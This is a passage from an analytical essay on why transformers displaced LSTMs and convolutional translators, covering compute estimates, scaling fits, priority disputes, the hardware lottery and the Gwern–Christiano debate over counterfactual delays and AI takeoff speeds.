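In English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer beat ConvS2S by 2.1 points with about a third of the training compute. In English-to-French, the larger one led by 1.3 points with less than a sixth of the compute, although the paper's text gives its score as 41.0, which would reduce the lead to about half a point. ConvS2S was close to the transformer in date and design but much less efficient to train. It was roughly level with the LSTM with experts, so convolution had not clearly beaten recurrence.

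Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations used in training by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an estimated speed for each type of GPU, rather than counting the operations each network performed. ConvS2S, for example, trained on German for 18.5 days on one GPU with an assumed speed of 6 trillion operations per second, which gives 9.6 × 10^18 operations. By this method, a network that leaves half of a GPU idle gets the same estimate as one that keeps it busy for the same time. The sevenfold advantage over GNMT calculated earlier from these estimates therefore combines fewer operations with better use of the hardware.

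### Large LSTMs and pre-training

Researchers were already making language models much larger before the transformer. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs on about 800 million words of text. The best model had around a billion parameters, most of them in the layer that scores the 793,471 words in its vocabulary. It lowered the best perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0, a reduction of about 14% in loss.

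Perplexity fell as the LSTMs grew, from 54.1 with 512 units to 48.2 with 1,024 and 43.7 with 2,048. Larger versions with dropout did better still. The best models were the largest that fitted into a GPU's memory, so hardware limited these LSTMs before larger sizes stopped helping.

The best result took three weeks on 32 GPUs. That is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the method Vaswani and colleagues used, or nine times as much as for the larger transformer. The LSTM probably performed far fewer operations, because the method assumes the GPUs were kept busy. Even so, its training run was much bigger than that of Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM, which used 10^17 FLOP. LSTMs did get substantial compute while they were still the leading design.

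But the dataset hid the main weakness of LSTMs, because its creators had shuffled the sentences and a model could gain little by remembering earlier ones. These results show that LSTMs improved with size on short contexts, which is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens.

Pre-training a language model on large amounts of text and then adapting it to other tasks also began with LSTMs. Dai and Le published a version in 2015. In April 2017, OpenAI reported that an LSTM trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had developed a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. In early 2018, ULMFiT fine-tuned a whole pre-trained LSTM for each task, while ELMo fed a pre-trained LSTM's internal values to a separate network.

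Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the first GPT model in June 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They also tested a version with an LSTM in place of the transformer. The table gives the average score on eight language tasks and the results on three of them.

| Model | Average | Grammatical acceptability | Sentiment | Inference between sentences (MNLI) |
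|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pre-trained | 74.7 | 45.4 | 91.3 | 81.8 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 69.1 | 30.3 | 90.5 | 73.7 |
| Transformer, not pre-trained | 59.9 | 18.9 | 84.0 | 75.7 |

Removing pre-training lowered GPT's average score by 14.8 points, while replacing its transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6, so a pre-trained LSTM did much better on average than a transformer without pre-training. The transformer's advantage varied widely between tasks, and the LSTM was slightly better at recognizing paraphrases in one dataset. An earlier OpenAI LSTM that processed text byte by byte had scored 93.2 on sentiment, compared with GPT's 91.3.

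This comparison probably exaggerates how much the transformer itself contributed. The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units, while the transformer had 12 layers, and Radford and colleagues don't report how much compute each used. They also didn't train an LSTM without pre-training, so the table can't show whether pre-training helps transformers more than LSTMs. On the other hand, they trained on whole books to provide long contexts, which should favor the transformer, but most test tasks involve only a sentence or two, so testing on longer texts might have shown a larger gap.

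The strategy behind GPT therefore didn't depend on the transformer, and at the scale of 2018 it also worked with LSTMs. Some researchers also worked with both architectures. Noam Shazeer worked on the billion-parameter LSTM, the mixture-of-experts LSTM and the transformer, and Alec Radford worked on the sentiment neuron and GPT.

### Inventions with more than one claimant

The residual connection is the clearest case of near-simultaneous invention. In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced highway networks, which also use shortcuts around layers. Jozefowicz and colleagues cite a language model from that August that already used highway layers. The residual network paper, by He and colleagues, appeared in December.

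The dates are not in dispute, but the credit is. A highway layer calculates

y = T·F(x) + C·x

where T and C are gates that depend on the input. If both gates equal 1, this becomes F(x) + x, the formula of a residual block. Schmidhuber therefore describes a residual network as a highway network with open gates.

The formula supports him, but in the version that the inventors mainly trained, C equals 1 − T, so the gates can't both be 1. If both equal one half, the direct path keeps half of the signal at each layer and only about a thousandth after ten layers. The network can preserve more of the signal by setting T close to 0, but then the layer contributes little. Residual blocks avoid this trade-off by dropping the gates, which was a real improvement but a small change to a published design.

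Schmidhuber makes a more ambitious claim about attention. In 1991, he described fast weight programmers, in which one network learns to change the weights of another while it processes a sequence. In modern notation, one version adds the table of products between two vectors, v_t and k_t, to a weight matrix at each step:

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t·k_tᵀ

Mamba-2 updates its memory in the same way, except that its memory also fades gradually. Reading the matrix with a query therefore also gives attention without softmax, usually called linear attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber described the equivalence in 2021.

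The mathematical correspondence is well documented, but it is an open question whether the 1991 system anticipated the transformer, as Schmidhuber argues. One reason for doubt is that the transformer uses softmax and keeps a separate key and value for every token, which gives it much better recall than the 1991 system's fixed-size matrix. The 1991 system also lacked the transformer's alternating blocks, residual connections and normalization.

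There is little sign of direct influence either. Vaswani and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's work with Hochreiter on the LSTM and on gradients, but not the 1991 report. This doesn't prove that none of them knew the idea, and Schmidhuber would still have priority for linear attention if they rediscovered it independently. But the idea existed for decades without leading to large language models. An early formula is therefore weak evidence that a working replacement was near, especially when the hardware of the time could not have tested it at scale.

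### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it isn't better than its rivals. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled large matrix multiplications badly. Deep networks became practical only when researchers repurposed graphics processors (GPUs). In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

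Software can have the same effect. Hooker notes that for decades the most popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited systems of logical rules much better than neural networks. She suggests that hardware may have more recently held back capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017. Ordinary processors run their unusual operations reasonably well, but GPUs and Google's AI chips run them very slowly.

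Hooker's argument partly fits the competition between LSTMs and transformers, though she doesn't compare them herself. Both designs consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well, but training an LSTM step by step through each sequence leaves much of the chip idle.

Vaswani and colleagues chose parts of the transformer's design to suit the hardware. The attention that Bahdanau and colleagues had used in 2014 scored each pair of words with a small neural network. The transformer uses a dot product instead, which takes a similar amount of arithmetic in theory but runs much faster because it can use highly optimized matrix multiplication. The dot product had worked worse than the small network when the vectors were long. If the entries of two vectors are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance equal to the vectors' length, d, so the dot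 products of longer vectors tend to be larger. When they are large, softmax puts almost all the weight on one word and its gradient nearly vanishes. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this caused the problem, so they divided the dot product by √d.

The benefit of parallel training soon became obvious. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes training a large transformer in 85 minutes on 16 machines, with a BLEU score of 29.3 for English-to-German translation. The year before, Vaswani and colleagues had needed 3.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs to reach 28.4. Training was almost 60 times faster with only 16 times as many machines, so newer chips or better methods must have contributed too.

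### Whether a good fit with hardware is luck

Hooker's definition contrasts an idea that suits the hardware with one that is superior. But in terms of what is necessary in practice, suiting the hardware seems to be part of being superior. Researchers want the best model they can train with the machines and time they have, and a design that leaves most of a machine idle is worse for that purpose.

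The transformer's fit with the hardware also seems unlikely to have been an accident, because Parikh and colleagues, Gehring and colleagues, and Vaswani and colleagues all presented parallel computation as an advantage of their designs. Hooker explains that chip designers turned to specialized hardware because general-purpose processors had stopped improving at their old pace. Chips were improving mainly by doing more operations at once, so a network that needed thousands of consecutive steps would have been at a disadvantage on almost any affordable chip of the period.

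The hardware lottery also leaves much of the transformer's success unexplained. The transformer beat ConvS2S, which also ran in parallel on the same kind of hardware. Idle hardware can't directly explain the LSTM's lower scaling exponent, because Gundlach and colleagues compared loss at equal numbers of operations. It also can't explain the limits on what a fixed-size state can recall. Chen and colleagues provide the best measurement of the hardware effect. Their recurrent translator matched the transformer with about the same number of operations but took twice the processor time. The difference in processor time would have been much larger for long documents than for single sentences.

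Still, Hooker's argument points to two ways an early advantage can grow, one of which is chip design. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, by the estimates she cites, so companies design for models that already have customers. Once transformers became dominant, chip designers had reason to optimize for them, and recurrent designs had to become parallel to compete.

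Training speed also affects how well researchers can tune a design. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune one small LSTM. If a design trains twice as fast, researchers can try twice as many settings in a month. Some of the transformer's advantage per operation may therefore come from better tuning that its speed made possible. Hooker herself thinks it is hard to determine whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

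## Arguments about a world without the transformer

Rivals such as ConvS2S show that several groups were close to the transformer by 2017, but not what would have happened if nobody had invented it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued about this in an online discussion in late 2021.

Their exchange grew out of a longer debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, about whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano thought single inventions rarely cause large jumps. He didn't count the move from LSTMs to transformers as an exception, because he thought its measured effect was too small. He added that he would be surprised if one idea made a method scale that hadn't before. Gwern replied that the transformer had done this.

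### Gwern's history and Christiano's objection

Gwern began with the scaling evidence. He wrote that hardly anyone had seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and he thought Kaplan and colleagues' results explained why, because their LSTMs seemed to scale poorly beyond that size. He also cited Droppo and Elibol's speech models, in which the transformer had the higher scaling exponent.

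He thought that without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 and found that it led nowhere. In this scenario, recurrent networks would have stayed below 100 million parameters, and researchers would have decided that they needed new ideas or more compute than they could expect for decades. He compared this to aerospace in the 1950s, when forecasters extrapolated from past gains in speed and predicted personal rocket vehicles.

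Gwern thought people could observe the counterfactual "by simply looking", because no recurrent network that scaled well had turned up. He also doubted that anyone would have built attention-free networks such as MLP-Mixer without the transformer, since their inventors seemed to have started from one and asked how much they could remove.

Christiano objected that nobody can observe a world without the transformer. What would have happened depends on what else researchers would have tried and how well it would have worked. He also asked what Gwern was removing from history, because LSTMs with attention were already popular when the transformer appeared. He might agree with Gwern about the consequences in some versions of this history, but he had little interest in a version he found implausible. Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. Christiano replied that transformers were a big deal but that Gwern's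 alternative history was a bad guess about what would have happened without them.

Christiano was right that the lack of a rival to the transformer proves little, because after 2017 many of the people who might have improved recurrent networks were working on transformers instead. Mamba appeared two years after the exchange, and xLSTM has since matched transformers on average loss up to about 10^23 FLOP. But both borrow heavily from the transformer's design, which fits Gwern's remark about MLP-Mixer. Gwern may have changed his mind, since another participant remembered him expecting recurrent and convolutional networks to perform well at scale with only minor changes.

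His claim about size is too strong. The 2016 LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues had around a billion parameters, although most of them were in the layer that scores the vocabulary. LSTMs also keep improving with more compute in Gundlach and colleagues' fits. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of a transformer's. Developers who had never seen a transformer might have accepted 14% as the normal gain.

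Gwern wondered whether his imaginary recurrent GPT-3 would have worked even as well as GPT-2. As a rough answer, the same fits predict a loss of about 3.0 for the LSTM and 2.5 for the transformer at GPT-3's training compute, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A transformer could reach 3.0 with about a nine-hundredth of that compute. If the LSTM cost $10 million, the equivalent transformer would cost about $11,000, less than the $43,000 Karpathy gives for GPT-2. So Gwern's doubt was reasonable, at least for a plain LSTM. But this calculation extends the LSTM's curve by more than six orders of magnitude, and it describes a one-layer network without attention.

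Gwern's own extrapolation from the speech results gave a much smaller gap. He assumed that the two architectures start out equal and that the transformer's compute then grows 36,400-fold, roughly the increase from the speech models to GPT-3. The LSTM would then need about 6.4 times as much compute as the transformer. He considered this a lower bound because the speech models had almost reached the irreducible loss, which left little room for a difference to show. However, Droppo and Elibol's exponents describe only the reducible part of the loss. Being close to the irreducible loss makes the exponents less certain, but it doesn't mean that the true gap is larger.

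### What would have to be missing

Christiano asked what Gwern was removing, and the effect on the field depends on that. The smallest change is that Vaswani and colleagues never write their 2017 paper. LSTMs with attention, ConvS2S and the recurrence-free network of Parikh and colleagues would still exist, so the field would stall only if everyone working on them missed the transformer for many years. Christiano said the transformer came about mostly by taking the LSTM out of an LSTM with attention.

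That makes the step sound a little too easy, since the transformer also needed several attention heads and scaled dot products to work as well as it did. Some of the people most likely to find it were also the people at Google who did. Even so, a delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade.

A larger change would be a world in which translation systems used attention to look back at the source sentence, but nobody used it within a single text. Translation would have lost little, judging by Chen and colleagues' recurrent translator. Language modelling would have lost more, because a language model has no source sentence and can look back only at the text it is continuing. Using attention to do that is self-attention, which this world would not have.

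Gwern's argument then holds only if researchers would have used attention every day in translation without ever trying it on a model's own text. That is hard to believe, because language modellers were already adding caches that searched earlier text for similar contexts, and by 2016 at least one group had used attention within a sentence in an LSTM. Researchers would also have to have missed hybrids like those of Lahoti and colleagues, which use attention in only a few layers.

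Gwern's prediction is more convincing if all attention disappears, for instance because Bahdanau and colleagues' 2014 paper attracts no interest. LSTMs would have kept improving, but slowly, and no amount of compute would have let a fixed-size state recall arbitrary long texts. The prediction still requires that nobody thinks of attention later, even though the problem it solved was obvious, since translations got worse as sentences got longer. It also requires that linear recurrent models don't take attention's place. Mamba-2 reads its memory by matching one vector against others, so researchers who started from linear recurrence could have developed something very similar to attention.

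The most extreme scenario removes every architecture that trains in parallel across a text. Laboratories could then have bought more chips but would have struggled to use them on long sequences, and Gwern's stagnation would almost certainly have followed. But no single accident could have prevented all the methods this scenario excludes: convolution, which LeCun and colleagues were using in 1989; linear recurrence with the parallel scan, which dates from 1990 or earlier; and the method in *ParaRNN*.

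Gwern's conclusion is therefore more convincing in scenarios that remove more innovations, but those scenarios are less plausible. The scaling fits for plain LSTMs apply to a scenario without any attention, so they can't show what would have happened if only the 2017 paper had been missing.

### Whether growing budgets make the transformer obvious

Forethought gives a reason to expect a short delay even if nobody was close to inventing the transformer. When an invention's advantage grows with compute, finding it takes less skill as budgets rise. In small experiments, a well-tuned old method can easily beat a rough version of the new one, but this gets harder as compute grows. Forethought imagines a world still without the transformer in 2026. A terrible first attempt at one might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but people would still notice it.

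The same reasoning works with smaller budgets. Suppose the first transformer wastes nine-tenths of its compute. The table uses the gains that Forethought takes from what is apparently an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' fits.

| Training compute | Good transformer's gain over the LSTM | Clumsy transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6× | 0.6× |
| 10^17 FLOP | 28× | 2.8× |
| Typical of 2017 | 91× | 9× |

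A researcher training models with 10^15 FLOP would conclude that the clumsy transformer is worse than an LSTM and might abandon it, even though it would easily outperform the LSTM at 2017 compute budgets.

By these figures, the training budgets of 2017 were enough to make the transformer's advantage obvious, and developers were already spending that much on LSTMs such as the one by Jozefowicz and colleagues. Somebody would still have had to try self-attention in a large language model, but budgets didn't have to keep growing first. This matters because Gwern's history suggests that budgets rose largely because spending more on transformers brought better results, so without transformers, they might not have kept growing.

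The argument has weaknesses that don't depend on spending. The table measures gains over a plain LSTM. A self-attention system that wasted nine-tenths of its compute would have lost badly to a recurrent translation system that also used attention and was as good as Chen and colleagues'. The large advantage would have appeared in language modelling with long contexts. Fewer researchers worked on that, and one of the main language-modelling datasets consisted of shuffled sentences, which provided no context beyond a single sentence.

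A badly implemented transformer might also be too unstable to train, as Chen and colleagues' transformer was without layer normalization. Forethought's example assumes that a bad implementation still trains but wastes compute. If training fails, the researcher gets no sign that a better version would be 90 times as efficient as an LSTM.

Five years passed between Martin and Cundy's linear recurrent networks and Mamba, which shows that an idea can take years to develop even while compute grows quickly. This doesn't contradict Forethought's argument, because linear recurrence had little or no advantage in loss over the transformer, so greater scale didn't make its value obvious.

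### How long the delay might have been

Suppose that nobody finds a substitute, so LSTMs have to catch up through compute alone. If an LSTM needs k times as much compute as a transformer, and budgets grow g-fold each year, it catches up after

ln k / ln g years

Gundlach and colleagues estimate from their fits that k is about 77 for 2017 budgets and 352 for 2023 budgets. The 2023 figure is relative to an older style of transformer. The table gives the delay for three growth rates, the last of which is the doubling every two years used in the earlier comparison with hardware efficiency.

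| Yearly growth in training compute | LSTM needs 77× | LSTM needs 352× |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold, as observed | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2-fold | 6.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 1.4-fold, with constant spending and better hardware | 12.5 years | 16.9 years |

The lags of about three and four years in the first row hold only if developers would have increased their spending on LSTMs as fast as they did on transformers. Gwern denies this, arguing that if a $10 million recurrent model had disappointed OpenAI, nobody would have paid for a $100 million one, and compute would have grown mainly because chips got cheaper. The delay would then be closer to the one in the last row, which differs from the first only in the assumed spending.

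Spending would probably have grown somewhat even without the transformer. Large LSTM runs came before it, and companies had other reasons to buy chips, such as image recognition and game-playing. In a later online discussion, one participant argued that compute began its exponential rise just before the transformer arrived. Hestness and colleagues also published their power laws for LSTMs in December 2017 without citing the transformer paper, so developers would have had evidence that larger runs bring predictable gains, though the gains were small for each tenfold increase in compute. The growth rate would probably have been somewhere between the first and last rows, but we can't tell where from the historical record.

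If only the 2017 paper had been missing, the delay would be much shorter, because the field would have fallen back on better systems than a plain LSTM. By Vaswani and colleagues' estimates, ConvS2S used 2.9 times as much compute as the smaller transformer on German and 6.5 times as much as the larger one on French. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, it would take 9 and 16 months to cover those differences. These delays are minimums, because the transformers also scored higher. Chen and colleagues' recurrent translator needed twice as many processor-hours as the transformer, a difference that compute growth would cover in about six months. All of these figures come from translating single sentences, and the gap would be wider for long texts.

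These delay estimates also assume that researchers would have stopped looking for a better architecture. If someone had found self-attention two years later, the field would have lost at most about two years, and probably less, because faster chips would already have been available.

### What the case implies about sudden jumps

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the wider debate. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which would give people time to see what was coming, though he puts the probability of a sudden change at about a third. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive step could resemble the first airplane or nuclear bomb, which did something no earlier version could do at all. Astral Codex Ten points out that each can find historical analogies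 that favor his side.

The transformer was a useful test because both men could check it against published results. Christiano had said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than quadrupling the compute. From the translation results in the 2017 paper, he then estimated that the transformer helped as much as using about 100 times the compute for German and 10 times for French. He accepted this as evidence against his view but expected such gains to shrink as more people worked on each problem. Another participant found that the same results could imply anything from no gain to a gain of more than 300-fold, depending on the calculation.

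Yudkowsky expected more ideas as important as the transformer. He thought that methods eventually stop benefiting from more compute, and that the older language models would have failed or leveled off at the scale of the first GPT. Christiano replied that almost any method breaks if researchers scale it far beyond the size it was built for without adjusting it along the way. They also disagreed about how researchers had learned to train deep networks without exploding or vanishing gradients. Yudkowsky considered this one great insight, while Christiano saw an accumulation of smaller ones from different groups, including residual connections, ReLU, batch normalization and better initial weights.

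Gwern took the transformer as evidence that large jumps are possible. One family of methods could not make good use of more compute but another could, and the later people discovered the second, the more unused compute would have been available for it. Forethought similarly notes that an algorithm worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 if people discover it later, at a larger scale.

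In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.28. If the transformer had arrived three years late and compute had still grown 4.1-fold a year, its gain on arrival would have been about 250 instead of 77. That compute growth is hard to reconcile with Gwern's own history, in which spending on recurrent networks stalls. If spending had stalled, the compute for the late transformer would have had to come from chips that companies had bought for other purposes, or from money they could raise quickly once the transformer worked.

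Christiano answered that a sudden jump requires a new method to be far better than the old ones at the scale where people already work. He would accept the transformer as a model for such a jump if the old methods had stopped improving at 10^25 FLOP while researchers were using 10^30, and a new idea then gave more than a tenfold gain. In reality, the transformer took over while training runs were small, and most of its advantage built up as the runs grew. A participant in the later discussion noted that a graph of language models' perplexity over time shows no clear break in 2017. The slope may change, but that could come from a change in how people measured perplexity.

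Christiano did think a modest invention could cause rapid change if AI developers were using only a small share of the world's compute. An idea that made larger models worthwhile could then lead them to expand very quickly. He thought this unlikely near the arrival of human-level AI, because developers would already have done most of the expansion they could afford. So he and Gwern disagree partly about how much more developers will be able to spend when the next such invention appears.

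Forethought estimates that the gain from better algorithms since 2017 is about 21,400-fold if compute budgets rise as they did, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. This suggests that AI systems improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would make slower progress than past trends imply. But Forethought thinks the past may be a poor guide, because larger budgets could make a different set of algorithms worth finding. Nobody knows how many of these algorithms there are or how much they would help.
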